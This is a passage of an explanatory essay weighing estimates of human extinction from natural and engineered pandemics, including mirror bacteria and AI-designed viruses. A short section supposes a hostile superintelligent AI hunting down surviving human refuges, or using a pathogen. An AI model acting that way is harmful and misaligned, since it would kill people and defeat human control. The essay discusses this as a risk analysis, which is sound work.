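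For a very lethal disease, this result also depends on people meeting fewer others as the population shrinks. In an ordinary epidemic, people who have recovered and become immune take up contacts that would otherwise pass the infection on. A disease that kills everyone it infects leaves no immune people, so it slows in this way only if each living person has fewer contacts. They probably would, since the survivors would be scattered and frightened.

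People also change their behaviour, and they have more reason to when a disease is deadlier. Thorstad (2023), in the blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, cites evidence that simple measures such as restrictions on movement may have cut COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. Fodor adds that a pathogen with a fatality rate of 99% or more would probably make people ill quickly, making them easier to find and isolate.

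Fodor's last point is the weakest. Lethality limits the spread of a disease only if people fall ill before they have infected many others. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but it usually takes years, and people can pass it on during that time. HIV spreads far too slowly to threaten the species, but it shows that a highly lethal disease need not have a short incubation period. A pathogen that survived in animals could also return after the first epidemic, once people had come out of hiding.

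### Outlasting countermeasures

Fodor argues that public health has made humanity much harder to wipe out. In the United States, the death rate from infectious disease fell by about 90% during the twentieth century. Fodor also claims that Western Europe has had no major pandemic since the early eighteenth century, which overlooks the influenza of 1918, but the general trend is real. Even if public health measures failed elsewhere, one country that kept the disease out would be enough to prevent extinction.

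Medicine adds another defence. Thorstad notes that COVID-19 was the first global pandemic that people ended with a vaccine developed during it. Fodor expects defensive technology to stay ahead because far more researchers work on preventing disease than on causing it.

But the number of researchers may matter less than timing. The first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and test, and factories then needed many more months to make enough doses. Nearly all the laboratory staff, factory workers and drivers needed for this work survived COVID-19. A much deadlier disease could kill them or drive them away, so the COVID-19 timeline may not apply.

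Extinction would require more than the failure of mass vaccination, though. A few thousand people with protective equipment, clean air and stored food might outlast the disease without a vaccine. Society could therefore lose the ability to protect most people long before it lost the ability to protect a few.

### Multiplying the conditions

Fodor combines arguments like these to estimate the probability that an engineered pandemic will cause human extinction over the next century. The estimate has five conditions, all of which must hold for humanity to die out.

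| Condition | Probability | Main reason for the low figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A pathogen that could cause extinction is biologically possible | 1% | The properties it needs seem to conflict |
| 2. People become able to make it within a century | 10% | Biologists understand too little |
| 3. Someone produces and releases it | 20% | Few people want to kill everyone, and secret testing would be hard |
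| 4. Public policy fails in all major countries | 10% | Success in one country might be enough |
| 5. Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% | Defensive medicine should advance too |

The estimate is the product:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002

Fodor's estimate of two in a million covers only extinction. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is about 17,000 times higher, but it also covers permanent collapse. Fodor's numbers come from verbal judgements, with "very unlikely" translated as 1% and "unlikely" as 10%, and Fodor asks readers not to take them very seriously.

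Fodor treats the conditions as roughly independent, but also says that each probability is estimated assuming all the earlier conditions hold. If so, multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the conditions are correlated, because the estimates already account for the correlations. If the probabilities are instead separate judgements about each condition, multiplying them is valid only if the conditions are independent.

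The table below assumes they are separate judgements. It keeps all five of Fodor's probabilities and changes only how the conditions depend on one another. Conditions not listed in a row remain independent.

| Relationship between the conditions | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.0002% |
| Policy and medicine always fail together (4 and 5) | 0.002% |
| Conditions 2, 4 and 5 always occur together | 0.02% |
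| All five overlap as much as possible | 1% |

The same five numbers are therefore compatible with any answer up to 1%, 5,000 times Fodor's. Some overlap is likely, though nobody thinks it is perfect. A pathogen that spread unnoticed would hamper both the public policy response and the search for a treatment, and a pandemic that overwhelmed governments would also disrupt laboratories.

Correlation between the conditions can also lower the estimate. Fodor argues that a world able to design an extinction-level pathogen would also be good at designing vaccines. If so, condition 5 is less likely when condition 2 holds, and the true product would be below two in a million.

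If each probability does assume the earlier conditions, 10% looks too low for condition 4. By that stage somebody has released a pathogen capable of causing extinction, which by Fodor's account spreads easily, works in many climates and kills people of all ages and backgrounds. Governments would face a far harder problem than any in the historical record. If conditions 4 and 5 each had a 50% probability, the result would be 0.005%, or 25 times as high.

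Neither change brings the total close to Ord's 3.3%. Fodor gives the first condition, that such a pathogen is possible, a probability of 1%, so the chance of extinction would be 1% even if conditions 2 to 5 were all certain. To reach Ord's estimate, someone would have to give the first condition a much higher probability than Fodor does, or expect permanent collapse to account for most of the risk. The XPT biorisk experts' median of 1% would also require a much higher figure for the first condition, unless they thought the other four were certain.

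The first condition also differs from the others because it concerns a fixed fact about biology, whether such a pathogen is possible. Giving it 1% means being nearly certain that it isn't, and the evidence above does not seem to support that much confidence. Raising the figure to 20% and leaving the others unchanged gives 0.004%, which still rounds to zero in most tables.

Splitting an outcome into many necessary steps can also make an estimate too low, because multiplying modest probabilities tends to give a tiny product even if none of them looks unreasonable. This is the reverse of the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom described. If Fodor had set each of the five probabilities too low by a factor of three, his estimate would be too low by a factor of 243, and the corrected figure would be about 0.05%.

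### What humanity's survival implies

A different argument for low risk does not require anyone to imagine a pathogen. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes give humanity a constant rate of extinction μ per year, the probability of surviving for at least t years is

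P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

where T is the total time for which the species lasts. A high μ makes a long history very improbable, so a long history is evidence against a high μ. The table shows the resulting upper bounds for all natural causes together, including asteroids and volcanoes as well as disease.

| Record of survival | Chance of lasting that long at the bound | Bound per year | Bound per century |
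|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | About 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | About 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | About 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

The second column gives the probability of the record if the true rate equals the bound, not the probability that the true rate is above the bound, which would also depend on prior beliefs about it.

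These are upper bounds, so the true rate could be far lower, but they cannot justify an estimate of zero for natural pandemics. Even the tightest bound allows a risk of 0.01% per century, which happens to match Ord's estimate for natural pandemics and the biorisk experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100.

Only survivors can carry out this calculation, so humanity's long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias using models of how long a species takes to develop science, and in most of them it was small. If the extinction rate had been very high, the few species that developed science would typically have done so early, and so would have a short history. The bias was severe only in models where science almost never arises early, such as one where it always takes close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such models implausible.

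The extinctions of other mammals provide some evidence that humanity could survive such a pandemic. According to Thorstad, disease is the confirmed cause of only one, that of a species of rat on Christmas Island. The rat lived in one small, remote place, whereas humans live almost everywhere. However, disease may have wiped out other species without leaving any evidence, since most infections leave no mark on bones.

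In 2018 David Manheim raised a more serious objection to the argument from survival, and Baum extends it. The argument assumes the risk has stayed constant or fallen. For most of human history people lived in small, scattered groups, so a very lethal pathogen could have wiped out one group and then died out with it, leaving no clear archaeological trace. Today the same pathogen could travel around the world by air. Cities are dense, a larger population has more contact with wild animals, and factory farms give diseases another route into humans.

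Some evidence supports this. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) describes a theoretical analysis in which more long-range travel turns local extinctions into global ones. Roos reports that DNA from burials near Lake Baikal shows that plague killed hunter-gatherers about 5,500 years ago. This DNA is the first direct archaeological evidence of a deadly plague outbreak in prehistory. So lethal epidemics did strike small groups, and at least one went undetected for thousands of years.

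Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could make a natural disease worse, but they think humanity's survival so far is still some evidence about the risk. Modern conditions would need to have raised that risk at least 14-fold under their loosest bound, and 870-fold under their tightest, for the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease to exceed 1 in 1,000. Medicine and public health have meanwhile lowered the risk.

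This reply works against very high estimates but not against moderate ones. If isolation used to stop nearly every lethal outbreak, the old risk may have been tiny, and losing that isolation could have multiplied it many times over, though nobody has measured by how much. Baum concludes that the historical evidence is consistent even with a high present risk of extinction from natural pandemics. That is logically true, but the claim that the risk is high would still need some positive evidence, and the points about travel and farming establish only the direction of the change.

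Neither side can apply the survival record to engineered pathogens. Our ancestors never faced them, so their survival is no evidence of how dangerous these pathogens are. Scientists have been able to combine DNA from different organisms for only about 50 years. Putting 50 years into the formula, with the same 1-in-10 standard, rules out only extinction rates above about 4.5% a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explicitly exclude new technologies, including biological weapons. One of the three, Ord, gives engineered pathogens one of the highest risk estimates.

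### Thorstad's criticism of Ord

Thorstad says Ord's book gives no argument strong enough to support either of its estimates, 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. He does not offer an estimate of his own.

For natural pandemics, Thorstad notes that Ord accepts the argument from survival and concludes that most of the remaining risk must come from permanent collapse. Ord gives no reason to put that risk at 1 in 10,000 rather than far lower. Thorstad doubts that anyone would expect an existential catastrophe if COVID-19 happened 10,000 times. A reader objected that the 10,000 pandemics should vary, and that some would be much deadlier than COVID-19. The reader is right, but nobody has worked out whether we should expect an existential catastrophe from 10,000 pandemics that vary in this way.

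Thorstad disputes Ord's evidence for the 1 in 30 estimate point by point. Ord lists accidents in which pathogens escaped from laboratories and warns about research that gives pathogens new abilities. Thorstad answers that the largest death toll modelled in a thousand-page report on such research, commissioned by the US government, was 80 million. Ord also describes a Soviet weapons programme with 9,000 scientists and more than 20 tons of smallpox. In response, Thorstad quotes a bioweapons expert who believes that in 20 years the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

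Ord and Thorstad also disagree about the danger from small groups. Ord worries that as biotechnology becomes cheaper, a group like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo will gain access to it. The cult killed people with nerve gas and tried to make a weapon from anthrax. Thorstad disputes Ord's claim that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and adds that a group with that motive would still need the means. He cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect any bioterrorist attack to use an imperfect pathogen and crude methods.

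Much of this evidence concerns what people have done or can do now, while Ord's estimate covers the next hundred years. Another reader made this point about amateur biology, which might be far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023. No data from 2085 exist, so requiring direct evidence would rule out every warning about future technology, including the correct ones. But the expectation that technology will improve fits an estimate of 1 in 3,000 just as well as Ord's 1 in 30.

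Thorstad argues persuasively that Ord's published arguments do not establish the figure. According to Fodor, Ord says that the estimates draw on more than the book contains, so readers cannot check them. Some secrecy is reasonable in this field, because a detailed account of how a pathogen could kill everyone might help someone make it. But readers outside the field must then rely on trust, and specialists disagree. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, call the risk of extinction from biological causes "presumably low", and Thorstad notes that many of their estimates are orders of magnitude below Ord's.

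Refuting the arguments for an estimate of 1 in 30 does not justify an estimate of zero. Thorstad observes that risks can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, and people rarely consider such numbers. But someone who gave engineered pandemics a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would also need an argument, because they would be claiming to know a great deal about the limits of biology and about everyone who might use it this century.

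### A pathogen cannot look for survivors

The difficulty of killing everyone also helps explain why some people treat AI differently from disease. In a passage quoted in a blog post by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser argued that humans are adaptable and that enough of them would survive most disasters, including "superviruses", in places such as stocked bunkers. By contrast, Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argued that a hostile superintelligent AI could "intelligently seek out and neutralize" the survivors if it saw them as a threat.

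The difference between a virus and an agent with goals matters most for the last few groups of survivors. A virus spreads only through existing contacts, so it cannot seek out an uninfected island, and it stops spreading when a population becomes too sparse. An agent with goals could notice the island and work out how to reach it, so 100 refuges would no longer provide 100 independent chances of survival. This fits the 2008 Oxford survey, whose medians implied that a catastrophe caused by AI was much more likely to end in extinction than one caused by a pandemic.

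The contrast between pandemics and hostile AI is weaker than it seems. Turchin and Green suggest that hunting down small, remote groups that posed no immediate danger might take more resources than a hostile AI was willing to spend, although this could change over time. Muehlhauser's argument also assumes that the AI is both hostile and extremely capable, so it concerns how such a disaster would end, not how likely one is.

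For pandemics, the contrast holds only as long as nobody is directing the disease. People who release a pathogen, or an AI that uses one, are agents that could watch what happened and respond, as long as they could survive and operate during the pandemic. A human group would face that limit early, because the disease could kill its members too. An AI would not catch the disease, but it might still depend on people to keep its power stations and computers running.

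## What could make the existential risk of a pandemic more than zero?

No disease has come close to killing everyone, so any estimate above zero has to go beyond the historical record. Some analysts extrapolate from the pattern of past death tolls to events far larger than any yet seen, while others reason about organisms that nobody has built. Both approaches make a stronger case for mass death than for extinction, though the difference is smaller for mirror bacteria.

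### Extending the curve of past deaths

For some kinds of disaster, large events become rarer at a steady rate. Wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, in which the probability that an event kills more than x people is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

X is the death toll, m is the smallest toll that the law covers, and α, the tail index, measures how quickly large events become rare. Every tenfold increase in the toll divides the probability by 10^α, whether from 10 deaths to 100 or from 100 million to 1 billion, so an analyst who knows α from small events can calculate the chance of enormous ones.

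Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied this to biological weapons. Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism had put α at about 0.5. If m is one death, the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is

(1/5,000,000,000)^0.5 ≈ 0.000014

or about 1 in 71,000. They assumed one attack a year, and assumed that 10% of attacks on this scale would lead to extinction, for instance because society broke down. The result is 1.4 in a million per year, or 0.014% per century. They made a similar calculation for war, with α at 0.41, a new war every two years and biological weapons responsible for a tenth of the very largest tolls. That gave 0.005% per century.

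These results depend heavily on α. If α were 1, the chance of passing 5 billion deaths would be 1 in 5 billion, about 70,000 times lower. The deadliest biological attack that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, by Japan in China, killed an estimated 30,000 people, so their curve extends to a death toll more than 150,000 times larger. They also switch between casualties and deaths. Their example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties was by Aum Shinrikyo, whose nerve gas attack in Tokyo injured thousands of people but killed fewer than 20.

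Even a perfectly accurate curve would give only p, the chance of an event of a given size. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that q, the chance that such an event ends in extinction, was 10%.

Grilo (2024), in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, fitted power laws to epidemics themselves, using estimates of the share of humanity they killed each year from 1500 to 2023. Grilo fitted the curve to the worst years only, then extended it to the point where one year's deaths equal the whole population. The number of years to include is arbitrary, so Grilo tried every possible cut-off. The table gives the cut-offs at which the answer changed direction and the most extreme one. The last column is calculated from Grilo's annual figures.

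| Smallest yearly toll included, as a share of humanity | Chance of extinction per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.202% | 1 in 4,900 | 2% |
| 1.31% | 1 in 1,200 | 8% |
| 7.30% (six worst years) | 1 in 1 million | 0.01% |
| 7.39% (three worst years) | 1 in 93,000 | 0.1% |
| 10.1% (two worst years) | About 1 in 10^34 | Effectively zero |

The answers differ by more than 30 orders of magnitude, and nearly all of that difference comes from adding the third-worst year to the two worst. Epidemics killed an estimated 10.3% of humanity in 1520 and 10.1% in 1519. Because these figures are so close, a line through them falls almost vertically, which makes a much worse year look impossible.

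The far end of the curve is based on little data. Grilo spread each epidemic's deaths evenly over its duration, so neighbouring years have similar death tolls, and the six worst years come from only two episodes, 1519–20 and 1545–48. The tolls for those years are also partly assumed, because Grilo corrected for missing records with a formula from an earlier analysis of war deaths. That formula multiplies the recorded deaths for 1520 by almost 16.

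Many of the deaths in the 1500s followed the arrival of Old World diseases in the Americas. A reader objected that humanity today, unlike people in the Americas then, has no larger outside population from which to catch diseases already well adapted to humans. Another reader, who had studied the same data, found that a power law with a cut-off at the top fitted well and gave much lower probabilities for extreme events. Some cut-off must exist because a pandemic cannot kill more people than there are, but no observed event shows where it begins.

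Grilo accepted much of this, and guesses that natural pandemics have less than a 1 in 10 billion chance per year of causing extinction. So the curves show that five centuries of epidemics cannot rule out extinction, but they don't show that it is likely. They also include nothing about remote islands or stocked bunkers, which matter most for the last few survivors.

The same data are more informative about mass death. Years in which epidemics killed at least 0.1% of humanity account for 94% of the average toll since 1500. Using only the years since 1900, Grilo calculates an average of 2.28 million deaths a year for a population of today's size, close to Madhav and colleagues' 2.5 million.

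### Laboratory accidents and the price of prevention

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also tried two approaches that avoid the power law. One uses the medians from the 2008 Oxford survey without adjustment. The other starts from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific's risk assessment of research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, to get 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would be existential, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

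Thorstad cited a report against Ord, apparently Gryphon's assessment, that gave a maximum of 80 million deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that this number applies to outbreaks of unmodified influenza viruses, and that other researchers have suggested some modified pathogens could kill up to 1 billion people. A billion deaths would still leave seven in eight people alive.

| Model | Existential risk per century | Cost per life-year, counting all future people | Cost per life-year, with a 5% discount rate |
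|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

(The low end of the survey row is the median for natural pandemics, although the paper is mainly about weapons.)

The cost columns answer a sceptic who thinks that such small risks are not worth any money. Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated

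cost per life-year = C/(N × L × R)

C is $250 billion, their rough estimate of the cost of bringing health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. N is the expected number of existential catastrophes in that century, L is the number of life-years each would destroy, and R is the share of the risk that the spending removes. They put L at about 10^16, which is roughly a population of 10 billion surviving for 1.6 million years. They set R at only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably try to defeat medical defences. With N at 0.00005, the lower power-law figure, the cost is $50 per life-year.

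By comparison, they calculate that spending the same money against a once-a-century biological attack that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people would cost at least $250,000 per life-year. Reducing existential risk therefore looks more than 100 times as cost-effective, even with their most conservative numbers.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from people who are not yet born. With a discount rate of 5% a year, which gives almost no weight to the distant future, only the survey model gives a cost below the $100,000 that rich countries typically accept paying for a year of healthy life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that the near-term benefits alone would justify the spending if the existential risk were above 0.01% a year. That is about 1% over a century, close to the XPT biorisk experts' estimate for engineered pathogens and far above the superforecasters' estimate.

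The comparison also leaves out ordinary pandemics. Madhav and colleagues' average of 2.5 million deaths a year comes to 250 million in a century. If better health systems prevented a fifth of these deaths, in line with the World Bank estimate that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, and each death prevented saved 20 years of healthy life, the $250 billion would buy life-years at about $250 each, before discounting. So the spending might be a bargain even if pandemics posed no existential risk.

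### Why engineered pathogens are different

Humanity's long survival is no evidence about engineered pathogens. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also give a biological reason to treat them separately from natural ones. Evolution tends to work against pathogens that are both extremely lethal and extremely contagious, but a person who wanted to kill everyone would look for that combination.

They point out that the worst properties all exist in nature, in different diseases. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it. The 1918 influenza reached almost every community in the world, and chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population. No known disease combines all of these properties. Their list shows that each one is possible, but it does not answer Fodor's argument that they conflict when combined in one organism.

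Some past populations have shrunk by far more than 50%. The Western Abenaki, a people of northeastern North America, lost 98% of their population in epidemics after contact with Europeans. The same percentage loss worldwide would leave 160 million people. Disease has also wiped out whole species of amphibians. A pathogen that can live in several species can persist after one of them dies out, so its hosts lack a protection that hosts of more specialised diseases have.

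The risk also depends on what attackers intend, and few want as many deaths as possible. An interviewee in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* reasons that COVID-19 cannot have been a deliberate attack, whatever its origin, because a deliberate one would have been more severe. That may be true of an attacker with that aim. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state programme had tried to build a weapon capable of ending humanity, though they worry that a state might want one as a deterrent. They also name small groups that favoured human extinction, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, but note that no such group has yet had the means to cause a global catastrophe.

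By 2025 Snyder-Beattie was running the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy. In an interview with Wiblin that year, he put the chance of a biological catastrophe that would "threaten human survival" at 1–3%. The interview's summary describes this as the risk of extinction in our lifetimes, a little stronger than his own words. Even 1% is about 70 times the highest power-law figure in the paper he co-wrote eight years earlier.

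The paper itself explains much of the gap. Its power-law and laboratory models use historical data, so they leave out the possibility that advanced bioweapons become cheap and easy to make, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered the main source of future risk. Snyder-Beattie's reasons in 2025 mostly concern this possibility. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons, biology has advanced for 40 years since then, and AI might allow a few dozen people to do what once took thousands. He also cites mirror bacteria.

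These are good reasons to expect the risk to be higher than a figure based on past attacks. They do not imply any particular number, and 1–3% remains one specialist's judgement.

But Snyder-Beattie thinks the danger is unusually easy to reduce. Microbes cannot pass through physical barriers, so he wants governments and philanthropists to stockpile reusable masks that cost about $10 and can be stored for 20 years. With cleaner indoor air and early detection, he argues, the masks could keep most people alive while researchers developed a treatment. If he is right, q depends heavily on preparation, since some pathogens could threaten human survival only in an unprepared world.

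### Mirror bacteria

The usual reasons for expecting survivors are weakest for mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. None exists, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create one in 10 to 30 years.

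In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise and break down microbes largely through molecules that fit together. When the fit depends on handedness, it fails if one of the molecules is reversed. Plants and animals rely on similar mechanisms. Viruses that attack bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still grow, because some nutrients have no handedness.

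The group included researchers who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most members were at first sceptical that these could pose a major risk. In the end, they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans.

Bacteria that lived in soil, plants and insects would not need human contact to spread, so the usual limits on an epidemic would not apply. Snyder-Beattie gives the example of an infected tree outside a house, with the wind carrying bacteria indoors. Quarantine would protect an island only until an insect or a bird brought the bacteria there. Differences between people would also offer less protection, because everyone's immune system works with molecules of the same handedness. And since the bacteria would have many other hosts, killing all humans would barely affect their survival.

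Medicine would be hard to scale up. Snyder-Beattie estimates that all US antibiotic production, including what farms use, could protect only about 10% of Americans, who would need the drugs every day for life. New drugs designed for mirror bacteria might help individuals, but Adamala and colleagues think it very unlikely that any countermeasure could stop the bacteria from spreading through ecosystems worldwide.

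Isolation also gives less protection against a pathogen that persists. With 100 isolated groups, at least one would almost certainly survive a single epidemic. But suppose each group has a 10% chance of dying out every year. The chance that a given group lasts t years is then 0.9^t, or about 0.5% for 50 years and 0.003% for 100. If the 100 groups are independent, the chance that at least one is left is about 40% after 50 years but only 0.3% after a century. These numbers are invented, and the yearly risk might fall as real survivors learned to protect themselves. But it is much easier for a refuge to outlast an epidemic than to keep bacteria out forever.

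None of this makes human extinction the expected result. The technical report behind the *Science* article, quoted by McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, warned that mirror organisms could drive "vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction". Humans are numerous, widespread and able to build shelters, so they are not vulnerable in that sense. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10% but probably not above 80%. He compares the result to everyone living without a working immune system.

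He is less worried about food. He says the United States has enough stored food and animal feed to last at least 18 months if every crop died at once, and could later feed its people on edible bacteria grown from natural gas. Growing the bacteria would require working factories and power stations, and so would producing a lifelong supply of antibiotics. People might therefore survive for as long as industry kept running, which makes a permanent collapse at least as serious a concern as rapid extinction.

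Mirror bacteria could raise the existential risk of a pandemic above zero even if they are unlikely to be released. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone creates and releases them this century, a 10% chance that the release is catastrophic, and a 10% chance that the catastrophe is existential. The product is 0.01%, more than five times the XPT superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk from all natural pathogens. The 10% chance that a release is catastrophic is the bottom of one specialist's range. The other two numbers are guesses, and nobody has the evidence to estimate them precisely.

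### What scientists dispute about mirror life

It is uncertain how completely mirror bacteria would evade human immunity. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that some ordinary bacteria have coatings made from the reversed form of amino acids, and that mammals can produce antibodies against these coatings. They conclude that the immune system is "not completely defenseless". But a full immune response requires cells to cut up foreign proteins, and they think this would probably fail with mirror proteins. They still judge that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

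The computer simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest that existing antibiotics would bind less well to mirror versions of the molecules they target. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that the evidence on whether mirror bacteria could evade immune systems is less certain, and quotes the biosecurity specialist Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who thinks a laboratory could test this fairly easily. Such experiments would not require making a mirror organism.

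Scientists also disagree about whether mirror bacteria could thrive in the wild. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, says nobody knows whether such organisms would be viable or competitive outside controlled conditions, and calls much of the discussion speculative. Snyder-Beattie concedes that mirror bacteria would have disadvantages, including scarcer nutrients and no ability to pick up useful genes from other bacteria. He expects traces of them almost everywhere, but does not think they would replace ordinary bacteria.

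In September 2025 the US National Academies held a workshop on mirror-image biology. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), list as open questions whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments, whether predators could eat them, and how quickly an immune system would respond. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. These were the views of individuals, and the workshop did not try to reach a consensus.

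Imperiale and Casadevall also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist undetected, since biologists cannot grow most microbes in the laboratory. If so, the biosphere may already be able to cope with them. They stress that there is no evidence of this, so it can lower an estimate of the risk only slightly.

Researchers agree much more widely about what to do. The synthetic biologist John Glass, whom Ireland (2026) quotes in the title *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, says nearly everyone now agrees that creating it would be a bad idea. Even so, no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium by February 2026, although UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended one and several US funders had ruled out funding such work. Researchers disagree mainly about related work, such as developing mirror molecules as medicines, and about where a ban should begin. Some still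 see benefits in mirror life itself. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that speakers at a Japanese symposium presented these benefits alongside the risks.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend starting on laws and treaties now because these take so long. They tell policymakers to treat countermeasures as "constrained contingencies", which fits the view of Adamala and colleagues that defences could protect only some people and places. If both groups are right, most of the reduction in risk has to come from preventing anyone from creating mirror bacteria.

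### Smith and Wilke on AI-designed viruses

A public argument in August and September 2026 was about more familiar organisms. In *Here's how we're all going to die*, the economist and blogger Smith (2026) imagined an angry teenager who uses an AI model to obtain several viruses that spread silently before they kill. Scientists design vaccines overnight, but most people are already infected. Antiviral drugs reach 5% of humanity in time, another 5% are naturally resistant, and the survivors return to a Neolithic way of life.

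Smith gave AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation and a 30% chance of causing "truly world-changing" destruction. Both numbers were off the top of his head, with no dates attached. His scenario leaves 800 million people alive, despite his title. It would be existential only if neither they nor their descendants ever recovered, and the story ends within months of the outbreak, too early to know whether they do.

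Belshaw (2026), in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, quotes a sharp reply from Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses on computers and develops AI tools for protein design. Wilke argues that viruses generally face a trade-off between lethality and contagion. Seasonal influenza spreads easily and is usually mild, while H5N1 bird flu is much deadlier but passes poorly between people. Nobody has done the basic science needed to escape this trade-off, and Wilke sees no reason to think an AI could do so without long and expensive experiments.

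He adds that the virus that kills the most people will be only moderately lethal, because people take a very deadly one seriously and stop it from spreading. He thinks COVID-19 was close to the worst case, and he is confident that an AI-designed attack that kills millions won't be a concern for at least a few decades.

The claim about COVID-19 is hard to reconcile with history. Smallpox spread well and killed around 30% of the people it infected. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that it killed about 500 million people in the twentieth century, perhaps ten times as many as the 1918 influenza. The 1918 virus killed a much larger share of humanity than COVID-19 did. Modern medicine would reduce such tolls, but these diseases show that a disease much worse than COVID-19 is biologically possible.

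Wilke's trade-off works better against extinction than against mass death. Suppose a virus kills half the people it infects, and the trade-off keeps it from infecting more than 20% of humanity. It could still kill 800 million people, enough for a global catastrophe by the XPT's definition. For infection alone to cause extinction, the share of people infected and the share of those who die would both have to be almost exactly 100%, so even a weak trade-off would prevent it.

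As the example of HIV suggests, the trade-off would matter less if a virus spread for a long time before making anyone ill, as Smith imagines. Wilke acknowledges that COVID-19 spread partly through people without symptoms. His answer to Smith therefore depends mostly on how hard it would be to design such a virus, and that could change. AI models can already write complete working virus genomes. *Scientific American* reported that viruses designed by AI kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, and eukaryote (2026) argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* that they are less novel than the reports implied, because the model was trained on many close relatives of the virus it produced.

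Neither writer gives much reason to expect extinction from a virus. Smith describes a collapse, and Wilke doubts that an attack could be much worse than COVID-19, so they disagree mainly about p, the chance of an enormous death toll. Even if Wilke is right about the next few decades, an estimate that runs to 2100 has to cover several decades after that. His argument also applies only to viruses that pass from person to person, not to bacteria that could live in the soil and infect people from there.

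## Can the probability be exactly zero?

A probability of zero behaves differently from a very small one when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

A hypothesis H, such as "a pathogen that could kill everyone is biologically possible", has probability P(H) before a piece of evidence E arrives and P(H | E) afterwards. If P(H) is zero, so is P(H | E), however strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis.

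Suppose one analyst gives this hypothesis a chance of one in a million and another gives it zero. Three laboratory results then come in, each 1,000 times as likely if such a pathogen is possible as if it is not. The first analyst's probability rises to about 0.1%, then 50%, then 99.9%, while the second analyst's stays at zero.

The statistician Dennis Lindley thought this "unreasonably rigid". In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), he proposed that when a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should have a probability of zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, because Oliver Cromwell had advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Lindley made an exception for matters of logic. For example, once a calculation has established the millionth digit of π, the other nine digits can have a probability of zero. The exception does not cover pandemics,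 because a disease that kills everyone is not a logical contradiction.

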